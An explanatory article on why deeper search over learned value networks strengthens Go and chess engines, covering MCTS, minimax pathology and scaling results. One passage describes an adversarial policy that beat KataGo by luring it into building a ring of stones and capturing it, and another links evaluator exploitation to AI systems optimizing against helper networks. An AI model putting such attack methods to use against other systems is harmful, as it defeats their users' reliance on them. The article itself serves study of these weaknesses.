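# Why search over learned value networks makes Go and chess engines stronger instead of exploiting their errors

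## How engines combine search with a learned evaluator, and why exploitation was expected

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game such as chess or Go. Most strong engines combine an evaluator with a search procedure. The evaluator, today usually a neural network, scores a position without playing the game out. The search procedure works through possible sequences of moves and uses the evaluator to score the positions where it stops. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), has this design, as do the open-source engines KataGo (for Go) and Stockfish (for chess).

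Engines usually play better when they have more time to search, even though the evaluator is never perfect and the search picks out whatever the evaluator scores highly. People often argue that a larger search should make play worse, because it has more chances to come across a position that the evaluator overrates.

### Policy and value networks

The number of possible Go positions has more than 170 digits. No computer can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so an engine has to stop somewhere and estimate how good the position is. For decades programmers wrote the formula for this estimate by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the 2016 version of Stockfish, which added up weighted features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety.

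AlphaGo Zero, the Go engine from which AlphaZero descends, learned its estimate instead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the network's input as a stack of 17 grids, each 19 by 19 like the board and filled with zeros and ones. Eight grids mark the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it. Eight more do the same for the opponent, and the last shows which colour is to move. The network needs the earlier positions because Go forbids certain repetitions, which are impossible to detect from the current stones alone.

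The network produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy is a set of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the Go board and one for passing. It is also called the prior because the engine has it before it searches. The value is a single number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. In a game without draws, 0.5 corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used a separate network for each output (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), and people still speak of a policy network and a value network even when one network produces both. Those earlier versions learned partly from human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned only from games they played against themselves.

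For chess, the AlphaZero network takes 119 grids as input, which also encode castling rights and move counts. Its policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program removes the illegal ones. Chess has draws, so the value is an expected result, with a win counting +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A value near 0 can therefore mean a dead draw or a position that either side may win.

### One visit of Monte Carlo tree search

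*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the policy network to a player's intuition about which moves to consider, and the search to the player working out what would follow. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo all use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree with the current position as its root and moves as its branches. Each pass through the tree, or visit, normally adds one new position. For every move in the tree, the program stores its prior, its number of visits, and the sum and average of the scores from those visits.

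A visit begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program picks the move with the highest sum of average score and a bonus. A formula called PUCT sets the bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and few visits so far. The program repeats this from each resulting position until it reaches a leaf, a position at the edge of the tree.

The program then expands and evaluates the leaf with one call to the network, which returns a policy and a value. It attaches the legal moves to the leaf, each with its prior from the policy and zero visits, and keeps the value as the leaf's score. AlphaGo Zero also rotated or mirrored the board at random before each call, since rotation and reflection don't change the rules of Go. If the game is over at the leaf, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

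In the last step, called backup, the program carries the leaf's score back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating its average. It reverses the score's sign at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Suppose a move has had three visits with an average score of 0.3, for a total of 0.9. If a fourth visit ends at a leaf worth −0.5 to the player who makes that move, the total drops to 0.4 and the average to 0.1, so the next visit may well go to a different move.

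AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 such visits per move during training, which took about 0.4 seconds. In matches, it played the move with the most visits, which is usually also the move with the highest average. Because it chose by visits, a move with one inflated leaf score had to keep its average up over further visits before the engine would play it.

The "Monte Carlo" in Monte Carlo tree search refers to the randomness in older programs, which finished every visit with a fast random game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the random games are gone and suggests "Deep Q Tree Search" as a better name. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, the policy controls the breadth of the search tree and the value controls its depth.

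Minimax, the older search method, scores a position by assuming that each side always picks its best move. The player to move chooses the highest score and the opponent the lowest, alternating down to the leaves, so minimax returns the score of a single leaf, whereas MCTS returns an average over many. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, a fast version of minimax that skips any line that provably cannot change the result. In DeepMind's 2017 comparison, AlphaZero, which uses MCTS, examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, and Stockfish about 70 million.

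### The argument that more search should find more errors

The worry about such a system runs as follows.

1. The evaluator makes errors, and some of its scores are too high.
2. Search prefers moves that lead to high scores.
3. Some positions have high scores because they are good, and others because the evaluator overrates them.
4. A larger search examines more positions, and so has more overrated ones to pick from.
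5. Therefore a larger search should more often choose a move on the strength of an error, and past some point the engine should play worse.

The first premise, that the network makes errors, is uncontroversial. The AlphaZero paper warned that a neural network may introduce "spurious approximation errors". When Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's networks on professional Go games, the mean squared error in predicting the winner was about 0.18, on a scale where a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. Part of that error arises because players sometimes lose won games, but some of it must be network error. The second premise, that search favours moves the network rates highly, is true by construction, as the selection step shows.

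*Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) argues that "an optimizer seeks out wherever its objective is too high" and that, if an evaluator is most wrong where its training data are thin, search will go there. The same concern applies outside games. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, considers AI systems that learn from the scores of a second, "helper" network. It judges exploitation more likely where the helper's score is the direct target of training, and says the risk depends on the main system's ability, including the computing power available for finding an exploit. Alignment researchers disagree about how far this reasoning holds.

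The argument is weakest in its last step, which concludes that the engine plays worse. Even if a larger search meets more overrated positions and sometimes picks a bad move because of one, it can also correct the network's errors. A search that looks three moves ahead may see the loss of a piece that the network missed. An error at one leaf may be too small to change the choice of move at the root, or other leaves may outweigh it. The argument also assumes that the search reaches the badly misjudged positions, although MCTS spends most of its visits on moves that the policy network already favours. Whether the harm exceeds the gain depends on the size of each, which logic alone cannot determine.

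### What exploitation would look like in the results

An engine exploits its evaluator when it chooses a move because the evaluator overrates it. This can't be determined from a single move, but it is likely happening if the engine's estimates of its chosen moves rise as the search grows while its actual results get worse. Overestimation alone isn't enough to show exploitation. If the estimates rise by ten points and the results by four, the engine is overconfident, but it has still improved.

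Segan and colleagues found that search exploited one version of a learned evaluator but not another. They studied the draft in the video game *Heroes of the Storm*, in which two teams take turns banning and picking characters before the match. The evaluator learned from 1.94 million drafts to predict which team would win, and MCTS searched for drafts that it rated highly. In the exploited version, the evaluator's inputs included win statistics that already counted the result of the game it was learning from, which made it overconfident. When MCTS used this version, the search's own score rose while the scores from independent judges fell.

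The pattern disappeared once the leak was closed. The researchers built simulated worlds from the same data, in which every team has a known true strength, and trained the evaluator from scratch inside them. There, the search's estimates averaged 0.6 percentage points of win probability below the true values, with an interval from 1.8 below to 0.2 above, so the search did not systematically overestimate. Replacing the learned values with the true ones still improved its results by 1.6 points. An imperfect evaluator can therefore make an engine miss good choices without drawing it towards bad ones that look good. These figures depend on the simulated worlds, and the researchers found that the statistical model behind those worlds understates its uncertainty about the teams that search prefers.

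The same study shows that exploitation is hard to measure without a reliable independent judge. Segan and colleagues point out that a search's results cannot be graded with the same function it searched. They therefore trained separate networks as judges on games that the drafting system had never used, but even these overrated the rarest 1% of human teams by 4 points. Nine expert players did not help either, because they agreed with the models on exactly half the pairs of machine-made drafts, as expected by chance.

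Chess and Go avoid this difficulty because two engines can play a game to its end, and the rules determine who won, whatever either evaluator predicted. Programmers do have to specify the rules precisely. AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a system for computers, because human scoring is not well defined when play stops before the players have settled their borders. Experimenters can convert many results into ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. They can also keep the network fixed and change only the number of visits per move, so that any change in results comes from the search. This makes games a cleaner test of the argument than almost any other use of a learned evaluator.

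### Misled by its own search, or by an opponent

Discussions of engine errors often conflate two questions: whether an engine's own search favours positions that its evaluator overrates, and whether an opponent can steer the game into such positions. An ordinary opponent tries to win with good moves and has no special knowledge of the engine's weak spots, so it is mainly the engine's own search that leads it towards errors. A hostile opponent adds a second search aimed specifically at finding those weak spots.

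The best-known case of the second kind is in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat one frozen version of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, and its own search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running enough search to be superhuman, although human amateurs beat the adversary easily. Its main strategy was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more, but it still won some games.

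This is a severe evaluation error that a large search failed to correct, but it is much weaker evidence that KataGo's own search selects for such errors. Professionals and enthusiasts used KataGo heavily for years after it appeared in 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before them. Gleave and colleagues add that such positions rarely occur in human games. In the lost games, KataGo's search does pick the moves that build the ring, because the evaluator rates them highly, but it took an opponent trained for the purpose to turn those moves into losses.

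The distinction affects what a rating can prove. An Elo scale ranks all players in a single order, but amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single order fits. Ratings also depend on who takes part. AlphaGo Zero's rating scale was tied to matches against human champions because games among AlphaGo versions alone gave unrealistically high numbers. If an engine's rating against ordinary opponents rises with more search, that is good evidence that its own search is not ruining its play, but poor evidence about how it would fare against an opponent who has deliberately looked for its mistakes.

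## How much strength each increase in search adds

The simplest measure of what search adds is the difference between an engine's rating with search and its network's rating without it. AlphaGo Zero's network can play without search by choosing the move with the highest prior. Silver and colleagues rated the network alone at 3,055 Elo and the complete program, with full search, at 5,185, a difference of 2,130. On the same scale, the network alone is slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which beat the European champion in 2015, while the complete program is far stronger than AlphaGo Lee (3,739), which beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

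A gap of 2,130 points means the bare network would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. If search did more harm than good, the bare network would have the higher rating. But two measurements don't show how strong the program is at the search budgets in between, or whether the gain shrinks as the search grows.

### KataGo's rating at three budgets

Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, placed KataGo at three search budgets on the scale of goratings.org, a website that ranks professional Go players.

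| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| KataGo, 1,024 visits per move | 4,629 |
| Shin Jin-seo, ranked 1st | 3,832 |
| KataGo, 64 visits per move | 3,563 |
| Xu Jiayang, ranked 20th | 3,559 |
| Kin En, ranked 860th | 2,501 |
| KataGo, no search | 2,500 |

Using the same network, KataGo would score about 18% against Shin, the top human at the time, with 64 visits and about 99% with 1,024 visits.

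Playing without search amounts to one visit, so increasing search to 64 visits takes six doublings and adds 1,063 points, or 177 per doubling. Going from 64 to 1,024 visits takes four doublings and adds 1,066 points, or 267 per doubling. Gleave describes the pattern as a constant gain for every tenfold increase in search. Three rough estimates aren't enough to show whether the gain per doubling is constant or growing, but they give no sign that it shrinks over this range.

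The gain per visit falls steeply. The first 63 extra visits add about 17 points each, and the next 960 add about 1 point each. An engine must double its computing for each further gain of the same size.

Tournament settings use far more visits, between one and ten million by Gleave's estimate. At 267 points per doubling, KataGo's rating would pass 8,000 before it reached ten million visits. That is only an extrapolation, and the gain per doubling must eventually shrink because Go is a finite game and nobody can improve on perfect play.

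### How the ratings are estimated

An Elo rating is an inference from game results. If players A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the model gives A an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)).

A program such as BayesElo, which DeepMind used for AlphaZero, finds the ratings that best fit all the results together. If A scores 91% against B, and B scores 91% against C, the model puts A 800 points above C and predicts that A would score 99% against C, even if the two have never played. Large rating gaps like AlphaGo Zero's depend on such indirect comparisons, since a direct match would need hundreds of thousands of games to produce a few wins for the weaker side.

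Most of the links in these chains are matches between related engines. Silver and colleagues' rating tournament for AlphaZero included successive versions from a single training run and one outside program per game: Stockfish for chess, Elmo for shogi and AlphaGo Lee for Go. The researchers fixed the outside program's rating at a published value and fitted the other ratings relative to it.

If related engines share a weakness, they never exploit it in games against each other, so ratings based on those games don't reveal it. Such ratings can also exaggerate progress. An engine with twice the search of an opponent using the same network can predict many of that opponent's moves, because both take their priors and values from that network. Doubling the search may therefore add more strength against that opponent than against an unrelated engine. KataGo's position on the Goratings.org scale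 is also less certain than the professionals' positions, because the site normally compares professionals who play each other, and KataGo does not play in their tournaments.

For these reasons, the evidence that more search adds strength is more reliable than the estimates of how much it adds. The ratings also don't predict results against adversaries, some of which still beat KataGo when it searches millions of positions.

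### Thinking time in chess and shogi

Silver and colleagues also varied the thinking time of AlphaZero, Stockfish and Elmo, then the computer shogi champion. They measured ratings relative to Stockfish or Elmo at 40 milliseconds per move, so the comparison included an unrelated engine. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than either rival. If search exploited evaluation errors, we would expect AlphaZero to gain less, because it relied on a neural network, a kind of evaluator the researchers thought prone to spurious errors, while its rivals used simpler formulas.

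Gains in chess look smaller than they are because many games end in draws. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times, drew 72 games and lost none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Against Elmo in shogi, where draws are rare, AlphaZero won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8. It lost more often than in chess, yet its score of 91% corresponds to a lead of 400 points.

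The same effect shrinks the gain from each doubling in chess. Suppose an engine with twice the usual time plays 100 games against itself with the usual time, wins 10 and draws the rest. Its score of 55% corresponds to an advantage of 35 Elo points. If a later doubling brings only 2 wins and 98 draws, the advantage is 7 points. Specialists generally believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so as an engine gets closer to perfection, the gain from another doubling should approach zero, even if the extra search never causes a bad move.

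### Exchanging training for search in Hex

Hex has a perfect player to measure against, at least on small boards, while Go and chess do not. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex because the rules are simple and the board can be any size.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them from matches of 1,024 games, in which each side played black half the time. The best snapshots also played MoHex, a separate program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and played it about evenly. Jones anchored the scale by setting MoHex's rating at zero, so a rating of −500 means 500 points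 below perfect play.

Jones trained every model with a search of 64 nodes, or positions in the tree, then had finished snapshots for the 9×9 board play with 1 to 512 nodes. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyzes the data, points out that the training search never changed, so any difference in a snapshot's rating comes entirely from the search it used in play.

The ratings followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelling off. For one network, with two layers of 128 neurons, the reanalysis fitted a smooth curve to some of the results, and that curve accurately predicted the rest.

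Training and search could also replace each other at a steady rate. A model trained with ten times as much computing needed only about a fifteenth as much for search to reach the same rating. For example, if the original model needed 300 nodes per move, the one with more training would need about 20. This exchange stops at one node, the smallest possible search.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's proposed explanation is that search only has to improve the choice in one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. An engine's developer also only has to train it once, while the user needs compute for search at every move.

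In these Hex results, ten times as much training compute adds about 500 points where the training curve is steep. If fifteen times as much search has the same effect, each doubling of search adds roughly 130 points, somewhat less than the KataGo estimates for Go.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) studied AlphaZero in Connect Four and Pentago. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), they found much the same relation between strength and training compute as Jones had in Hex, and a similar one for network size. Neumann and Gros also note that a smaller network takes less compute to run, which can matter when a player has limited time for each move. The number of visits is therefore an imperfect measure of compute. A larger network may choose better moves when both get 64 visits, but still lose to a smaller one that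 completes several times as many in the same time.

Jones noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games, and compared this with a toy model suggested by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence. The model also doesn't account for errors in the estimates an engine uses to choose moves, because its players always know which of their numbers is the highest.

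### Diminishing returns and harm

A curve can level off without search doing any damage. On Jones's scale, an engine whose curve levels off at zero already plays perfectly and has nothing left to gain. If the curve levels off below zero, either search can't correct the remaining errors, or it introduces new ones about as fast as it removes old ones. Only a falling curve would show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Jones describes the Hex curves as sigmoids, which never turn down, but the tests stopped at 512 nodes and used a board less than a quarter the size of a Go board.

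Nobody knows where perfect play lies on the rating scale in Go or chess, so a flat curve would be ambiguous. A match between two copies of an engine, one with twice the search of the other, can still show whether the extra search does net harm, if the match is long enough to rule out luck. A score of 51% for the copy with more search would mean that the extra search helped slightly, while 49% would mean that it made the engine worse against that opponent.

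### Different searches over the same network

The search algorithm can vary as well as the amount of search. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) compared six versions of MCTS, all using the same trained networks, in chess and 9×9 Go.

Two of the versions used PUCT. The others came from Gumbel AlphaZero, a later variant that combines priors and search results by a different formula. It gives each move a new probability proportional to

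prior × exp(A / η),

where A is the move's advantage, meaning its estimated value minus the average over all moves, weighted by their probabilities. The smaller η is, the more the search results override the prior. The standard version uses a single η for all the moves in a position. Oren and colleagues gave each move its own:

η = β(1 + σ²/τ²).

Here σ² is the estimated variance of the error in A, τ² describes how much the true advantages are likely to vary, and β sets the overall pull towards the prior. The researchers assumed that the error variance of a move's value is inversely proportional to its number of visits. As a simplified example, suppose σ² equals τ² after one visit, so the move's advantage gets half weight. After nine visits, σ² is a ninth of τ², and the advantage gets 90% weight. A high score from a single visit has less influence than the same score from many visits.

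Each method also had a version with an extra network output that estimates the value of every move before the search tries it. All six versions played each other at several search budgets, from a fixed set of openings and with both colours. The new formula with the extra output was the strongest at every budget in both games, and PUCT was the weakest in almost every case. Without the extra output, the new formula matched or beat the standard one at most budgets, but not at 8 or 24 visits. Oren and colleagues tuned its settings at 64 visits and used them at every budget, so they caution against ranking the methods at any particular budget.

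A rating at a given number of visits therefore depends on both the network and the search method. In an experiment on 9×9 Go, each version of Gumbel AlphaZero trained its own networks in five runs. The new formula led the standard one by 108 points without the additional output and by 277 with it. The additional output made the standard version weaker. The output's estimates appeared noisier than the ordinary value, so a plausible explanation is that they help a search that accounts for their uncertainty and hurt one that doesn't. Because the networks differed as well as the searches, this experiment can't separate the effect on search from the effect on training.

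### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

An engine that beats every human may still be far from perfect play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, starting each game with two stones already on the board. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

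*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game heavily after KataGo played an unexpected move early on. In the second, Shin chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won by 4.5 points, although KataGo fought back in the middle of the game and Shin said afterwards that defeat had seemed likely at one point. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) reports that Shin won the third game by 11.5 points by avoiding fights and holding on to territory.

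Nothing in these accounts resembles the ring-capturing strategy of KataGo's adversary. Shin appears to have won with ordinary sound play, by protecting a lead.

That lead was worth about 17 or 18 points at the start, so KataGo made up some 13 points in the second game and about 7 in the third. These figures are rough, since a player who is ahead will often give up a few points for safety. The defeats show how small a superhuman engine's advantage can be in points, though they don't prove that KataGo made mistakes, because even a perfect player would lose if Shin's errors gave up fewer points than the handicap was worth. By the 2023 estimates, KataGo would score 99% against Shin in even games with only 1,024 visits per move, yet a head start of two stones was enough for Shin to win the match. Three games at 20 seconds per move are thin evidence, and 观察者网 also cites a Korean newspaper's observation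 that KataGo had previously dominated professionals at the same handicap. Still, if an edge of a dozen points is enough to beat the best human almost every time, a perfect player could be several stones stronger than KataGo, which would leave plenty of room for further search to improve its play.

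## How looking ahead cancels or amplifies evaluation errors

More search usually helps in the match results. Part of the explanation is backup, which can remove an evaluator's errors or make them worse, depending on the game and on how the engine combines the scores.

### Correcting an overrated move

Suppose an engine must choose between moves A and B. The evaluator estimates the engine's chance of winning as 0.70 after A and 0.55 after B, so without search the engine would play A. The engine then applies the same evaluator to the positions after each of the opponent's replies. All scores below are the engine's chances of winning.

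| Move | Score without search | Scores after the opponent's replies | Minimax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.65, 0.38, 0.60 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.54 |

The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the engine, so minimax scores A at 0.38 and B at 0.54, and the engine plays B. The original 0.70 no longer affects the choice. The engine corrected the error using the same evaluator, because the problem with A was easier to recognise one move later.

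Move A would have kept a high score only if the evaluator had also overrated the position after the second reply. If the opponent had three good replies, the evaluator would have to overrate the positions after all three. If it had a 10% chance of overrating each position, independently of the others, it would overrate all three once in a thousand cases. But the errors are often related, as in the games where KataGo's search did not detect that its ring of stones was in danger.

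Minimax can also introduce an error. If the position scored 0.38 is really worth 0.62, the engine rejects a good move because of one bad score. Searching one level deeper may correct this, since the engine can then look for a strong answer to the opponent's reply.

### Opposite biases in a two-player search

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours positions the evaluator overrates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse, while choosing the lowest favours positions it underrates. A game search alternates between these two choices, so the biases partly offset each other.

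For example, take four positions that are each worth exactly 0.50, and an evaluator that scores each one at 0.40 or 0.60 with equal probability. A planner without an opponent picks the highest score, which is 0.60 unless all four are 0.40, so its average estimate is about 0.59. Now suppose the same positions arise in a game where the engine has two moves and the opponent has two replies to each. Minimax gives a move 0.60 only if both replies score 0.60, which has a probability of one in four. The engine's average estimate is then about 0.49, so the opponent's choices change an overestimate of about 0.09 into an underestimate of about 0.01.

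The biases don't always cancel this well. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko measured them in *Search Versus Knowledge*, using the chess endgame of king and rook against king, where a database gives the exact number of moves to checkmate. They added random noise to these numbers, used them as an evaluator, and searched up to 32 plies deep (a ply is one move by one player). The noise was as likely to favour White as Black, yet the search's estimates were too favourable to White at every noise level. White chose last in each line, so most of the scores available to Black one level higher were already too favourable to White, and Black's choice didn't undo the bias.

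This did little harm to White's play, because the bias shifted all the scores by similar amounts and mostly preserved their order. Once Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the average bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth when the noise was moderate. White's play against a perfect defence also improved with depth and then levelled off, when the noise had a standard deviation below 3 moves. With more noise than that, White couldn't give checkmate within the 50 moves allowed.

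### Averaging in Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS takes longer than minimax to reject move A. After one visit to A itself and one to each reply, A's average is 0.58, still above B's 0.55. But the search chooses the opponent's replies by what is good for the opponent, so further visits tend to go to the reply that scores 0.38. One more visit there with the same score lowers A's average to 0.54. With 16 visits to that reply and 2 to each of the other two, the average is 0.44. It moves towards the minimax score as visits concentrate on the opponent's best reply, but the weaker replies always keep some weight.

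Averaging makes MCTS less sensitive than minimax to a single bad score. If 100 leaf scores have independent errors of similar size, the error in their average is typically a tenth as large, but averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the leaves share.

The disadvantage of averaging is that it includes moves a good player would never choose. If the opponent has one winning reply to a move and many poor ones, the move's average is too high until most visits go to the winning reply.

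### Finished games

The score of a finished game is exact, so it adds no evaluation error to the search. If one reply to move A is checkmate, minimax rejects A no matter how the evaluator scores the other replies. MCTS averages that loss with other results, but checkmate is the opponent's best possible result, so the search visits that reply more often and A's average falls.

Exact results also improve the estimates of earlier positions. Even if the evaluator misjudges a position two moves before a forced checkmate, a short search gives it an exact score, which minimax can then use higher up the tree. A search that covers every line to the end always finds a best move, but in chess and Go this is possible only when the game is nearly over or the outcome is forced.

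### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found model games in which deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions, an effect known as pathology. Beal had hoped to prove that backing up values through the tree makes errors less likely, and he called the result "disappointing" (quoted by Sadikov and colleagues).

A simple version of the model has two moves in every position and no draws. The evaluator labels each leaf as a win or a loss for the player to move, and its mistakes at different leaves are independent. At a given level of the tree, let

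- k be the share of positions that are lost for the player to move,
- p be the probability that the search labels a lost position as won,
- q be the probability that it labels a won position as lost.

The same quantities one level higher, closer to the root, are k′, p′ and q′.

A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. Since the leaves are independent,

k′ = (1 − k)².

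The search wrongly labels a lost position as won if it misjudges either of the two positions that follow:

p′ = 1 − (1 − q)².

When q is small, this is nearly 2q, so backup almost doubles the error rate.

A won position has at least one winning move, and the search labels it as lost only if it misses every winning move. If both moves win, it has to make two mistakes, with probability p². If only one wins, it has to miss that move and judge the other correctly, with probability p(1 − q). Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

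q′ = [k²p² + 2k(1 − k)p(1 − q)] / (1 − k′).

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) analyses the effect of looking one move ahead with an evaluator that is wrong equally often about wins and losses. If the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time and the player has two moves, looking ahead reduces the error rate to 1% when both moves win and to 9% when only one does, but raises it to 19% when both lose. The player is therefore less likely to miss a win but more likely to see one where none exists.

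Over many levels, the losses outweigh the gains. If k is about 0.382, it stays the same from one level to the next. The table below shows the formulas' results for starting error rates of 10%. The last column is the probability of choosing the wrong move when one move wins and the other loses, (p + q)/2.

| Levels searched below each move | Lost positions labelled won (p) | Won positions labelled lost (q) | Wrong move |
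|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 18% | 20% | 19% |
| 8 | 25% | 37% | 31% |

*Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (Luštrek, 2004) gives these formulas for any number of moves and finds that the error approaches 50%, the same as guessing. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proves a similar result for an infinite class of trees and almost every possible evaluator. As the search gets deeper, all the available moves become more likely to receive the same score, and when they do, the engine has to choose among them at random.

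Pathology also occurs in a game with actual rules. In a game invented by Judea Pearl, two players take turns cutting a board of randomly placed ones and zeros in half and discarding one half, until a single square decides the winner. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) evaluated positions by counting the ones left on the board. When 15 moves remained and only one of the two available moves was winning, a search one level deep chose correctly 58.8% of the time, and a search 13 levels deep only 50.1%. A search 14 levels deep was always right, because it reached positions close enough to the end for the evaluator to be exact.

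### Why chess and Go mostly escape

In Nau's and Beal's models, neighbouring positions have independent values. In chess and Go, a single move usually leaves most of the board unchanged, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions. Nau tested the effect of this similarity by changing how the squares in Pearl's game get their values. In the new version, every move in the game tree adds or subtracts one point at random, and a final square is a one if the total along the path to it is positive. Positions that share most of their history therefore have similar values. The moves and the evaluator stayed the same, but the pathology disappeared. With 14 moves left, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7% with a one-level search to 98.1% with a 12-level search.

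Pearl doubted that positions in real games are so closely related, since a player can ruin almost any chess position with one bad enough move. His own explanation was that real games contain many blunders that end the game early. A search that reaches these endings can reliably score the positions just before them, and a deeper search reaches more of these endings.

Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, supports this with an experiment on two versions of an evaluator. Minimax was pathological with the version that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the version that recognised them at various levels. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites a related mathematical result that a pathological tree becomes normal if each position has a high enough chance of ending the game.

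A third explanation is that real evaluators give graded scores, whereas the simple models allow only wins and losses. Luštrek built trees in which each position has a numerical value close to that of the position before it, and added random noise at the leaves. Deeper search improved decisions under nearly all settings. Luštrek also compared the scores that the chess program Crafty gave to about 450,000 positions with its scores after each possible next move. Most moves changed the score only slightly, as the model assumes.

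*Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) explains how taking a maximum can reduce noise. If the evaluator underrates the better of two moves, the other move may have the higher score, and taking that score limits the underestimate. If the evaluator overrates the better move, the other move usually has no effect. The maximum therefore tends to vary less than the two scores it came from. This stops working if the evaluator has too few distinct scores, far fewer than a value network can produce, because repeated maximums and minimums remove the extreme values until only two are left.

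Graded scores also make the evaluator less likely to confuse wins with losses deep in the tree. Each move changes the value by a limited amount, so positions just below a balanced root are also nearly balanced, while positions further down may be clearly won or lost. Suppose a win is any value above 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A position worth 0.1 gets a negative score 31% of the time, and one worth 0.5 does so less than 1% of the time. *Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) concludes that this fall in the error rate is enough to prevent pathology, even if neighbouring positions are otherwise unrelated.

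Pearl's game seems to contradict this, because its evaluator gets much more accurate towards the end, yet deeper search still does harm. Both results can hold if deeper search helps only when the evaluator improves faster than backup multiplies its errors. In Pearl's game, a one-level search chooses correctly 58.8% of the time with 15 moves left and 76.5% with 7 left. That improvement is too slow to make up for the errors that accumulate over the levels in between.

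Deeper search can still lead to worse decisions in some positions, which are called pathological. Zuckerman and colleagues review an earlier study by Nau and others, which found that 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in chess endgame databases were pathological, although deeper search helped overall. The African board game Kalah was pathological throughout when players had enough moves to choose from. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every game in which both sides can win has some pathological positions. They modified minimax to estimate the error in each score and to stop searching where a deeper search would increase it. Their version made better decisions than ordinary minimax in simulated trees, and in Kalah when pathology was common.

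### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Most of this research concerns minimax, but *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) tests UCT, an older form of MCTS. UCT has no policy network, so its bonus for rarely visited moves doesn't depend on a prior.

Nguyen and Ramanujan generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. When the player to move is winning, one move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate. Every move keeps the win at a critical rate of 0, and only one does at a rate of 1. They drew the evaluator's scores at random from those Stockfish gives to won and lost chess positions. They created 500 games for each setting, most with a maximum length of 50 moves, and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 visits.

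When the critical rate was 1, more search led to worse decisions in every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and the bonus for rarely visited moves was large, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

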